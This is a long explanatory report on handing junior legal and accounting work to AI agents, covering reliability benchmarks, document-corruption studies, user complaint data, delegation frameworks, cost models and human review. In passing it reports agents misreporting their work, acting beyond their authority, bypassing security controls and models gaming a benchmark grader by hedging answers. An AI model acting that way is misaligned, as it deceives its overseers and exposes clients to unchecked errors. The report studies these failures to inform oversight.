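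The 2.6 per cent figure is a Pass^k score, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in every one of k tries. The more lenient Pass@k is the share on which at least one of the k tries succeeds, and Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. If an agent completes a given task with probability p, and its tries are independent, it succeeds in all k tries with probability p^k and in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging these probabilities over all the tasks gives Pass^k and Pass@k.

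Two agents with the same Pass@1 can have very different Pass^k scores. Suppose one agent always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four, while another has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding on every task. Both have a Pass@1 of 60 per cent. Over eight tries, the first agent's Pass^8 is still 60 per cent, while the second's is less than 2 per cent. Once a firm had found out which six tasks the first agent could do, it could give it those, but it would need to check all of the second agent's work to use it safely.

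In January, Gemini 3 Flash passed 13.4 per cent of the APEX-Agents tasks on all eight tries and 36.7 per cent at least once. It therefore failed about 63 per cent every time and passed the remaining 23 per cent only some of the time. These inconsistent tasks are the most dangerous for a firm, because a partner who tries the agent once and likes the result may conclude that it can do the task.

Newer agents look more like the first agent in the example. Bennett and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3 per cent of the revised tasks on all four tries. An agent with the same chance of success on every task would pass only about 22 per cent of them on all four tries, even at the leader's 68.6 per cent success rate. Most of Astra's successes must therefore have come from tasks it could do repeatedly, which is encouraging for delegation.

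Still, four or even eight successes in a row are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails one time in ten has a 43 per cent chance of passing eight tries in a row. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails less than once in a hundred, a firm would need about 300 consecutive successes on comparable work.

Agents are also less likely to complete a task correctly when it has more steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would get a whole 20-step task right about 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20). At 95 per cent per step, the figure drops to about 36 per cent. To get the whole task right 99 per cent of the time, the agent would need to get about 99.95 per cent of the steps right, or make about one error in 2,000 steps.

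This calculation relies on three assumptions that aren't quite true: every step matters, errors are independent, and nothing later corrects them. An agent that misses the amendment on its first search may find it on the second, and a badly worded search for cases may do no harm. But agents also lose things they had already got right. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) attributes roughly seven in ten failures of the top three models to flawed reasoning. A model might spot a discrepancy early and then leave it out of the final journal entry.

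METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, then fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate. The 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. If every minute of work carries the same risk of failure, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours has an 80 per cent horizon of a little over three hours and a 99 per cent horizon of less than nine minutes. METR's curves don't rely on this assumption, so the real gaps will differ. Its tasks also come mostly from software and other technical work, so the horizons are at best a rough guide to how long a legal or accounting task an agent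 can handle. But a firm that wants to rely on an agent's client work needs a success rate much nearer to 99 per cent than to 50 per cent, so the shorter horizons are more relevant to it.

### Damage over repeated edits

Professional documents go through many versions, and an agent can damage a document while carrying out a sensible instruction. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, by Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), measured this damage across 52 types of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, Python code and music notation. It concluded that current language models are "unreliable delegates".

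Long chains of edits are hard to grade because each edit can have many acceptable results. The researchers avoided this problem by pairing each edit with another that reverses it. In one example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it then merges the files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. A program scores the result by its content, so a recipe loses no points if 200 g of butter becomes 0.2 kg, but loses many if it becomes 800 g. The main experiment put 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits.

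| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure by edit 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

The three best models in the study lost about a quarter of the documents' content on average. A model counted as ready for delegation on a document type if it scored at least 98 per cent after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard for 11 of the 52 document types, and Python was the only type for which most models met it.

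Models often completed a round trip almost perfectly, then lost ten points or more in a single one. These severe failures accounted for about 80 per cent of all the damage, though the averages make the decline look steady. So a supervisor who checks the first few versions closely and finds no errors can't assume that later ones will be sound. The better models also tended to corrupt content, while weaker ones deleted it. Corruption can be harder to spot, because a changed figure in a ledger looks like any other figure, whereas a missing paragraph may leave a visible gap.

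Results were worse under several conditions common in office work. GPT 5.4 preserved less in longer documents, and did better when the researchers removed related files that it didn't need. Giving it tools to read and write files and run code lowered its final score from 71.5 to 68.3 per cent, though the researchers used a basic set-up and did not claim that it matched the best available.

After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft published a clarification. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the test as a deliberate stress test with little human checking between steps, and notes that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. Microsoft sells such systems, but the point is fair, because few clients ask for 20 large restructurings of the same document with nobody looking at it in between.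 Models are also improving quickly. GPT 4o preserved 14.7 per cent of the content, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5 per cent. Developers have released stronger models since.

Multiplying early error rates to predict the final score was too pessimistic in these results. If GPT 5.4 had kept losing content at the rate of its first round trip, it would have ended with about 56 per cent instead of 71.5. Early scores were also a poor guide to which model would score higher at the end. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, but GPT 5 finished at 48 per cent and Kimi K2.5 at 64.

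### How delegation goes wrong for users

Benchmarks mostly grade the result, but users also care about what an agent did along the way. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied users' complaints in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find those describing an agent that departed from what its user expected. They found 6,623 instances and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups. The examples in the table apply the groups to the supply contract.

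| Kind of failure | Share of instances | What it might look like in the contract example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running on, wasting resources or stopping early | 29.0% | The agent rereads the same judgments for an hour |
| Ignoring instructions or the agreed plan | 26.8% | The partner asks for English cases and gets American ones |
| Misreporting its actions, tools or sources | 17.3% | The agent reports that it checked for amendments, but never did |
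| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | It emails the supplier without asking |
| Overconfidence, flattery and similar faults | 6.8% | The memo presents a disputed point as settled |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The memo includes another client's terms |
| Meeting a target but missing its purpose | 1.9% | Told to cite three cases, it adds three irrelevant ones |

These shares aren't failure rates, since people rarely post about work that went well. They also reflect the people posting, who were largely programmers. Misrepresented sources made up only 0.8 per cent of the instances, though false citations embarrassed Pinsent Masons, Sullivan & Cromwell and Deloitte. A law firm would do better to use the list as a checklist than as a ranking of its risks.

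Mittal and colleagues then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users. The kinds of failure that users rated most serious also tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice, such as an agent bypassing a security control or misreporting what it had done. These ratings are opinions, only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and people may judge a failure to be serious partly because it is hard to see. But the pattern fits the Microsoft results, where sudden, silent failures caused the worst damage.

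The study also gives reason to distrust a supervisor's general impression of an agent. When first asked for an example of an agent falling short, only 36 of the 73 users described a specific failure. When shown concrete scenarios, the users recognised many more failures from their own experience. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, yet nobody in the study had mentioned it unprompted. A partner who says the agent has been fine so far may be right, but a written record of its errors would be much better evidence.

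### What a junior flags and an agent does not

The tests described above don't show how agents' error rates compare with those of first-year staff, because they compare agents with experienced professionals or with an expert's list of criteria. An agent that passes 84 per cent of the APEX-Agents tasks could be better or worse than a typical trainee. The comparison that follows is therefore based more on reasoning than on measurement.

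Much of a junior's value to a partner comes from flagging doubts about the draft. A careful trainee might note that an amendment is unsigned, that two emails give different delivery dates, or that they can't answer the question about damages, so the partner can spend her time on those points. People often claim that language models can't do this because they never express doubt.

Cork v Smith disproves that claim. The program flagged a problem there and the human didn't, although the program's warnings were about the wording of the invented rule when they should have been about its substance.

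An agent's warnings help a reviewer only if the agent is more likely to mark wrong statements than correct ones. Suppose a memo makes 100 statements and five are wrong. If the agent marks all 100 as needing verification, the partner reviewing the memo is no better off than with no marks. If it marks ten, including four of the wrong ones, she can find those four errors by checking a tenth of the memo. She still can't assume the other 90 statements are correct, because the fifth error is among them.

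Models can also express too much doubt. In July 2026, Mercor found that some were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one, which Bennett and colleagues call "scattergunning". The old grading rewarded this because its criteria only required the right answer to appear somewhere in the response. The revised test gives such answers no credit, and some older models that hedged despite explicit instructions not to lost more than 20 per cent of their score.

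Mercor reasons that a banker has to choose one number for a valuation. That makes sense for a test whose files always contain a single right answer, but client files often don't contain one. If nobody knows whether the parties signed an amendment changing a contract's notice period, the best memo gives both possible periods and explains what would determine which one applies. A test that always has an answer can't show whether an agent would recognise this situation, and a developer who trains for high scores on it might teach the model to pick one answer in such cases. APEX-Accounting has a similar gap, since it doesn't test what agents do when they need clarification.

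The Reddit reports suggest that agents ask too rarely. Mittal and colleagues counted 276 cases in which an agent took a consequential step without checking with its user, and 81 in which an agent asked when it should have carried on. Users may complain more about unchecked steps because they do more harm, but those are also the errors a firm should worry about more in client work.

Agents are also inconsistent about looking for information. On the revised APEX-Agents tasks, Bennett and colleagues found that a model might search the project's emails and find the missing instruction in one run, then not search them in the next. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 searched them in about 15 per cent of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93 per cent. A trainee who had to explain a missed amendment to a partner would probably look for amendments from then on. An agent will do so only if someone changes its instructions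 or stores the correction where the agent will read it, and even then it may not do so every time.

### One fault across many clients

When a firm replaces many juniors with one agent, a flaw in how the agent works can affect all the work instead of one junior's share. Suppose 20 trainees each review ten supply contracts, and 40 of the 200 contracts have an amendment saved in a separate file. A trainee who never looks for amendments will get about two contracts wrong, while an agent that reviews all 200 the same way will get 40 wrong.

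This matters even if the agent is no more likely to make mistakes than a trainee. If each trainee, and the agent, has a one in 20 chance of having this blind spot, the firm can expect two wrong contracts on average either way. A few clients will usually be affected if trainees do the work, whereas with the agent there will probably be none, but there is a one in 20 chance that the same error will affect all 40.

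A repeated fault has the advantage of being easier to find. Someone who properly checks ten of the 200 contracts at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 40 errors, but that chance would be only about 10 per cent if there were two errors. Once the firm knows the cause, it can correct the agent's instructions and search for every contract affected. Errors that come and go between runs lack this advantage because they turn up in different files each time, much like a tired trainee's slips.

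Changing the model can fix some faults and introduce others. On Mercor's accounting test, even the top model fails tasks that lower-ranked ones solve, so a firm that upgrades to it may find that the new agent fails at some work the old one did well. Partners would have to learn the new agent's strengths and weaknesses, as they would a new trainee's, but the agent would be working on every client's file from the first day.

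## Deciding which tasks to hand over

A firm needs more than success rates to decide what to delegate. Even if an agent writes termination letters as well as any solicitor, the firm may not want it to send them, because a letter sent on the wrong day could put the client in breach. Another agent might suggest ten court decisions for a legal argument, of which six are irrelevant. That is a poor success rate, but a trainee can throw out the six in half an hour, whereas finding the other four by hand might have taken a day.

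A task is delegable if a firm can give it to an agent and still answer to the client for the result. That depends partly on capability, meaning whether the agent can do the task, but also on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone would notice it in time.

### What makes a task fit to delegate

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect how someone should delegate it. The paper is a proposal without experiments. Much of it concerns future markets in which agents hire other agents, but several of the characteristics apply just as well to a law firm today.

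The most useful of them is verifiability, which is how much effort it takes to confirm that a result is right. Tomašev and colleagues put computer code with automatic tests at the easy end and open-ended research at the hard end. Much professional work is partly easy and partly hard to verify, because checking what a document contains usually takes less effort than finding what it lacks. A partner can open every case cited in a memo and compare the quotations in a few minutes. To find out whether the agent missed a case, she would have to do the search herself, which is most of the work she handed over. The missed amendment in the supply-contract example is hard to catch for the same reason.

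Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it to an outsider. For irreversible tasks, they propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. An agent has no money of its own, so unless its vendor agrees to pay, the firm must have the agent stop and ask.

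The size of the possible loss often has little to do with how long a task takes or the seniority of the person who used to do it. Reading a notice period takes a minute, but misreading it could cost the client more than any other error in the memo. Footnote formatting, which also looked like safe work, contributed to Deloitte Australia's refund.

A task may also depend on things nobody has written down. For example, the manufacturer's managing director may want to keep the supplier, whose owner is an old friend, despite its late deliveries, and only be looking for a way to put pressure on him. A trainee who sat in on the phone call would know this, but an agent with the client's whole folder would not, and might write a correct memo about ending the contract when the client had no use for one. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recommends delegating only self-contained tasks that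 the person delegating understands well. When the knowledge is still in someone's head, he suggests giving instructions step by step and watching the responses, then delegating once the task is clear enough to describe. Weiss draws this advice from design theory and doesn't test it, but it matches how a sensible partner treats a new trainee.

Confidentiality is a reason to tell the agent less. Tomašev and colleagues point out that tasks needing a lot of background also expose more private information. If the client is secretly planning to buy the supplier, the partner could get better advice from the agent by disclosing the plan, but the information might then reach people at the firm or the software vendor who should not have it. In OpenAI's GDPval test, models did worse with less context, so withholding information also risks worse work.

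The law requires a person to perform some tasks but only to sign others. An accountant who must sign a set of accounts can still have an agent prepare them, as long as she checks them well enough to take responsibility for them. A witness can get help with the wording of her statement, but the account of what she saw has to come from her.

Firms can trade some of these criteria against each other. Sending a letter is irreversible, but the risk may be acceptable if a partner can check the letter properly in two minutes beforehand. If the law requires a person to do the task, however, a firm can't make up for breaking that requirement by being careful elsewhere.

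### How much work an agent could take over

*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) estimates how much of the world's work passes a narrower test. In the paper, "delegability" means what is technically feasible with the agents publicly available in October 2026, regardless of what employers want or the law allows. Two language models rated 18,796 task descriptions from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, on a four-level scale. The examples below apply the scale to the supply contract.

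| Level | What the agent does | What the person does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0. No meaningful role | Nothing substantial | The whole task | Inspecting late deliveries at the warehouse |
| 1. Augmentation | Helps at each step | Produces the result | A trainee writes the memo with a chat assistant |
| 2. Partial delegation | Carries out substantial steps alone | Does an essential step, or reviews and corrects the work before use | The agent drafts the memo and the partner checks it |
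| 3. Full delegation | Completes the task | Assigns it and accepts the result | The agent lists the delivery dates from 40 invoices |

By this measure, 35.2 per cent of task time in world employment is at least partly delegable, and only 2.5 per cent is fully delegable. "Task time" is approximate here, because the researchers weighted tasks by importance and frequency. When they used the models' own estimates of how much working time an agent could take over, the figure was 29.5 per cent. For professionals, 69.9 per cent of task time is at least partly delegable, though very little is fully delegable. Partial delegation is still useful for junior work, because it corresponds to the existing arrangement in which a senior person reviews what a junior produces.

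The models also flagged obstacles for each task. One of the four flags, accountability, means that law, a licence or professional liability requires a person to perform or sign the work. It applied to 44.8 per cent of professionals' work, weighted in the same way, and to 10.8 per cent of clerical work. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño illustrate the difference with two tasks. A language model can speed up a radiology report, but a licensed radiologist still has to read the images and sign. An agent with access to both the bank statement and the ledger can reconcile them from start to finish.

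The accountability flag is a useful warning, but it isn't legal advice. It combines tasks that a person must perform with tasks that a person need only sign, even though an agent can do most of the work on tasks that only need a signature. The models also judged the legal position from a short description of an American job, without looking anything up. Another flag, for systems and data that an agent would not normally reach, covered 64.2 per cent of professionals' work. A firm can solve the access problem by giving the agent a login, but it then has to deal with confidentiality.

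The percentages depend a lot on the rater and the prompt. One model's ratings gave a world figure of 35.3 per cent and the other's gave 51.4. On a sample of 1,500 tasks, the model the researchers relied on most rated 37.6 per cent as at least partly delegable under a neutral prompt, and 56.8 per cent under a prompt describing it as a coding agent with tools. People also rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. They judged 50 tasks fully delegable, and the models' combined rating put 42 of those at partial delegation. So on those 50 tasks, people and models mostly agreed that an agent could do the work but disagreed about whether someone still had to check it. A firm will find the need for checking harder to judge, and can't determine it from a general rating of occupations.

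Full delegation was most common for tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes, by the models' own estimate. Longer tasks tend to include at least one step that needs a person, which is a reason to divide them.

### Changing the task or its terms

A firm that can't delegate a whole task may still be able to delegate parts of it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule they call "contract-first decomposition", which allows delegation only when the result can be verified precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the person delegating splits the task and applies the same test to each part.

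The supply-contract memo splits fairly well into parts that can be checked. An agent can list every document in the folder with its date, and anyone can compare the list with the folder. It can also extract the notice clauses, which the partner can read in the original, and find cases on serious breach, which a trainee can open. The partner still has to decide whether the deliveries were late enough to count as a serious breach and whether ending the contract is wise. A checklist can't verify those judgments, however finely the task is split, so under the proposed rule she would keep them. The document list is worth having on its own, because it would have exposed the missed amendment.

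Changing what an agent may do can help as much as changing the task. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) builds its guidance around this idea. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* appeared in January 2026 and asks organisations to assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent. According to IMDA, the risk depends on factors such as the range of actions open to the agent, whether those actions are reversible, and how much autonomy the agent has. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch statement from the ministry responsible, describes four kinds of measure:

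- choosing suitable uses and limiting the agent's autonomy, tools and data
- defining the important points at which a person must approve
- testing agents and controlling which services they can reach
- informing and training the people who use them

Letting an agent draft client emails but not send them is a simple example of the first measure. It prevents the agent from taking an irreversible action and still saves most of the time.

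The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies and added case studies, including one involving the accounting and consulting firm PwC. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new material covers automation bias, which MDDI describes as the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has been reliable in the past. A firm that hands over a task because the agent has done well so far should therefore expect its reviewers to become less careful in checking it.

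The terms of a delegation are easier to check if someone writes them down. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, studied this for programming. His "delegation contract" is a written instruction, with no legal force, that has four parts. For the supply contract, it might look like this:

| Part | Meaning | In the contract example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | The goal, its limits and what counts as success | Advise whether the client can end the contract, and from what date |
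| Authority | What the agent may read, change or run, and what it must not do | Read the client's folder and a legal database; send nothing |
| Work package | The result, and the evidence that comes with it | The memo, every document opened, the notice clauses in full, and any open questions |
| Acceptance context | Who reviews the work, and against what standard | The partner compares the documents opened with the folder and reads the notice clauses herself |

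Schmalbach gave two AI models ten small jobs in a program of about 600 lines, such as fixing a planted bug or correcting the documentation. The agent received either a normal, well-written request or an explicit contract with the same information. Three AI reviewers, all running on one of the two models, scored each piece of work without knowing which version the agent had received.

All 64 runs passed hidden tests, and no agent touched a file outside its limits, so the contracts didn't make the work more correct. They did improve the evidence given to reviewers, raising the score for sufficient evidence from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5. The score rose in 22 of 30 matched pairs and fell in none. Of the agents with a contract, 80 per cent stated known limitations, compared with none of those working from a normal request. Agents with a contract used 13 per cent more tokens, the units of text that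 models process, and took 38 per cent longer. In four of the 64 runs, Schmalbach also required a section on remaining risks. All four agents wrote one, which no agent had done unasked.

A firm should ask for the evidence it wants, because the agent probably won't provide it unprompted. But the experiment doesn't show that the extra evidence helps anyone find mistakes, since the work contained no failures to find. An agent that must list limitations will usually list some, whether or not they are the ones that matter. The agents' reports can also be wrong. In one run, the agent reported repairing four failing tests when there had been only two, and one of the three reviewers didn't flag the discrepancy. This is why the list of documents opened in the contract example should come from an automatic log.

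### When the cheaper route costs more

A hypothetical research memo shows how some of these criteria affect cost. A junior would spend five hours on it at £60 an hour, and the partner's review would cost £200, for a total of £500. An agent would cost £20 to run, so the total with the same review would be £220.

Suppose 10 per cent of the agent's memos contain a harmful error and the partner catches 80 per cent of those errors. That leaves an error in 2 per cent of memos. Suppose the junior makes such an error in 5 per cent of memos and the partner, who knows the junior's weak points, catches 90 per cent of them. That leaves 0.5 per cent. If an error that gets through causes an average loss of L pounds, the expected cost of each memo is:

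- agent: 220 + 0.02L
- junior: 500 + 0.005L

The agent saves £280 at the start but adds 0.015L in expected losses. The two routes cost the same when L is 280 ÷ 0.015, or about £18,700.

| Loss if an error gets through | Expected cost with the agent | Expected cost with the junior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £1,000 | £240 | £505 |
| £10,000 | £420 | £550 |
| £50,000 | £1,220 | £750 |
| £100,000 | £2,220 | £1,000 |

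Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue, though without figures, that the rigorous monitoring needed for high-consequence work can make using AI more expensive than using a person. They also suggest that some tasks are too small and safe to justify an elaborate delegation process.

The £18,700 threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the memo is harder to check and the partner catches only 60 per cent of the agent's errors, the threshold falls to £8,000. If the agent's error rate halves to 5 per cent and she still catches 80 per cent, it rises to £56,000. If the error rate stays at 10 per cent but a better check raises the catch rate to 95 per cent, the agent's reviewed memos would contain no more errors than the junior's. The agent would then be cheaper however large the loss from an error, provided the extra checking cost less than £280 a memo. So spending part of the saving on review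 can be worth more than waiting for a better agent. A firm would have to measure its own rates before relying on these figures.

The sum also leaves out several losses, including the fees a firm loses when a client stops trusting it. Pinsent Masons paid little for its invented rule, but it was reprimanded in a public judgment. Suppose a bad memo loses the firm £10,000, and at that figure the agent is cheaper than the junior. If there is also a one in four chance that the client leaves and takes £40,000 in fees, the expected loss rises to £20,000 and the junior becomes cheaper.

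An average also hides the risk of many errors occurring at once. If each bad memo costs the firm £10,000, using the agent for 100 memos would save £13,000 on average, and about two bad memos would get past review. Suppose instead that the agent's errors all come from one hidden fault, which has a 2 per cent chance of spoiling all 100 memos and getting past review. The average loss is the same, but the firm has a one in 50 chance of losing £1 million in exchange for an average saving of £13,000. A large firm might accept that risk, but a small one probably shouldn't.

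The junior also gets some training from the five hours of work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people often build expertise through the narrow, repetitive tasks that agents are most likely to take first. The partner can catch errors in the memo partly because she once wrote such memos. If nobody at the firm does this work for ten years, its future reviewers may catch fewer errors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving juniors some tasks at the edge of their ability, even when an agent would be more efficient.

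Finally, the client usually suffers the loss before the firm pays for any of it. A firm that counts only its own expected payout as the loss, L, will hand over more tasks than its clients would want.

### Five junior tasks, sorted

The table starts with the task that is easiest to hand over. "Filing" means submitting a document to a court, regulator or tax authority.

| Task | Checking the result | Undoing a mistake | Other obstacles | A sensible handover |
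| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconciling a bank statement with a ledger | Cheap, since the totals must agree | Usually easy until the accounts are final | The agent needs access to the client's accounts | The agent does it; a person checks unmatched items and adjustments |
| Reviewing documents | Cheap for what the agent found, expensive for what it missed | Possible until someone relies on the review | Often confidential | The agent reads everything; a person rereads the valuable documents and a sample of the rest |
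| Writing a research memo | Cheap for citations, expensive for missing cases | Possible until the client acts | The client's aims may be unwritten | The agent finds and quotes sources; a person opens them and decides on the advice |
| Emailing a client | Quick for tone, slower for facts | Often impossible once the client has read it | Depends on earlier conversations | The agent drafts; a person sends |
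| Filing a document | Cheap for the form and deadline, slower for the content | Sometimes possible, but the mistake may stay on record | A person may have to sign | The agent prepares; a person approves the final version and submits it |

Reconciliation is the best task to hand over, even though agents still fail most of the month-end tasks in Mercor's accounting test on the first try. A firm can let an agent attempt it because most failures will show up as a difference between two totals. But an agent could make the totals agree by inserting an unsupported adjustment, so a person needs to check the adjustments even when the totals match.

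In document review, the risk is that the agent sets aside a document that matters. Suppose it marks 1,000 contracts as containing nothing unusual. If a lawyer reads 60 of them at random and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the agent was wrong about fewer than one in 20. That could still mean nearly 50 missed problems. The firm may accept this for small office leases, but in a merger, one of the missed problems might be in the contract that the deal depends on. Weiss recommends reviewing at least a sample of delegated work. For client work, a sample is enough only where the firm could tolerate an error in any of the documents nobody read.

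A firm should sort individual pieces of work as well as job titles, because the same trainee may write client emails that carry very different risks. One email may confirm that some documents have arrived, while another tells the client it can end a contract. An error in the first would cause little harm, and a firm might reasonably let an agent send it eventually. The second is legal advice, and the partner should check it as carefully as she would a memo.

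Filing is last, though it may be the easiest of the five for an agent to carry out. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño use filing a tax return as an example of a task that an agent can take over. But filing also sends any uncaught mistakes outside the firm. An agent could change a document after approval as easily as the junior at Pinsent Masons did, so the person who approves a filing needs to see the exact version that will go out, and the agent should have no way to alter it afterwards.

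## Human review: where it sits and what it catches

A person still checks something in all five of those handovers. In the worked example of the research memo, much of the case for using the agent rested on the assumption that a partner catches 80 per cent of its errors. The real catch rate, the share of errors that a reviewer finds, depends on what she looks at and when, how much time she has and how well she knows the work.

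### Six points at which to stop and check

A firm can pause an agent's work for review at any of six points. The table applies them to the supply-contract memo and its missed amendment.

| Review point | What the partner looks at | What she can catch | What she will probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | A misunderstood question, or no step for finding amendments | Anything that goes wrong later |
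| Sources | The log of documents and judgments the agent opened | The unopened amendment, or a judgment from the wrong country | A misreading of something the agent did open |
| Draft | The memo, beside the clauses and judgments it relies on | False quotations, misread cases, weak reasoning | Documents and arguments the memo never mentions |
| Before delivery | The exact version the client will receive | Late changes, a wrong attachment, a wrong recipient | Mistakes in the draft she has already approved |
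| Before an irreversible act | The termination letter, on the day it is due to go | A wrong date, or a client who has had second thoughts | Mistakes in the advice behind the letter, unless she reopens it |
| Sampling afterwards | A few finished memos, some weeks later | A fault the agent repeats across clients | Most one-off errors |

A partner who reads only the finished memo is unlikely to notice that the amendment is missing. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI in legal work, calls this kind of gap an error of omission. Errors of commission, such as a made-up citation or a misquoted source, appear on the page, where a reviewer can check them.

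A reviewer can find the missed amendment by comparing the agent's log with the client's folder, because the folder holds a fixed number of files. But nobody has a complete list of the judgments that might be relevant to serious breach, so a missed case remains hard to find at any review point.

Some errors of commission are also easy to miss. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries of real cases harder to spot than plainly wrong citations. One described legal research tools that often cite a real case for a principle the case doesn't support. A reviewer who only confirms that the case exists will miss this error, so a proper check includes reading the relevant passage.

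Early checks make mistakes quicker to fix. If the agent's plan doesn't include a search for amendments, the partner can add one with a single sentence, whereas the same omission in a finished memo may mean rewriting half of it. But agents don't always follow an agreed plan, so approving the plan doesn't replace checking the sources. Many of the Reddit users in the study by Mittal and colleagues complained about this.

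### An experiment with planted errors

Williams argues that nobody can rely sensibly on a legal AI tool without knowing how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure. Existing studies measure how often particular tools fail, but not how easily people catch the failures. To measure that, researchers need documents with known errors.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, ran an experiment of this kind with managers in human resources (HR) and finance instead of lawyers. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives, of whom 857 went on to the experiment. They analysed the responses of the 813 who passed an attention check.

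Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many as possible of five documents with planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. The documents were the same for everyone in a field, but the researchers randomly gave each manager one of three accounts of who had drafted them:

- an AI tool that the manager had used
- an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, who reported to the manager
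- a human employee called Alex, who also reported to the manager

The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the catch rate, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that pointed to real errors. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either rate is low.

Across all the managers, the labels made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. But in the earlier survey, 23 per cent of managers said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. In that group, the "AI employee" label had a clear effect compared with "AI tool".

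| Outcome | All managers: "AI tool" | All managers: change with "AI employee" | Firms that list agents: "AI tool" | Firms that list agents: change with "AI employee" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Catch rate | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for another reviewer, at a cost | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
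| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

In firms that list agents, the label lowered accuracy by about 16 per cent, raised requests for further review by 44 per cent and made managers feel less responsible for the documents. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass cites a manager whose organisation has an agent called Kevin. The manager said that when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

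The result needs some caution because only about 60 managers in this group saw each label, if the 23 per cent share held in the experiment. A difference that appears in one subgroup but not in the whole sample can be due to chance, although Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided the managers by AI use, industry or company size. Managers in firms that list agents may also differ from others in unmeasured ways.

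The draft is dated 13 March 2026 and marked preliminary. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports on a July version with a new subtitle and the same 16 per cent figure. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by some of the researchers, gives the fall in errors found as 18 per cent and doesn't limit it to a subgroup. Its figures for responsibility, 9 points less for the individual and 8 more for the AI, match those for the subgroup in the March draft. A reader of the summary alone would think the label affects managers in general, which the experiment did not find.

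Wiles told HCAMag that managers who ask for another reviewer are "kicking it down the road", but the draft also supports a kinder reading. The experiment paid managers for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught most. The average manager caught fewer than half, so asking was often the right decision. In firms that list agents, the "AI employee" label made managers' requests match their performance about 17 percentage points more often, so many of them may have known they had reviewed badly.

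For a firm planning its reviews, the catch rate of 41 per cent matters more than the label. About two-thirds of the managers surveyed were directors, vice presidents or executives, and all of them reviewed this kind of document at least every quarter. They still missed most of the planted errors, and those who thought a person had written the documents did no better. They had only twenty minutes for five documents, so a partner with an hour for one memo should catch more. But if a partner in the earlier memo example caught only 41 per cent of the errors, whether the agent or the junior wrote the memo, about 6 per cent of the agent's memos and about 3 per cent of the junior's would still contain an error after review. The loss at which the agent stops being cheaper would fall from £18,700 to about £9,500.

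### What a second reviewer adds

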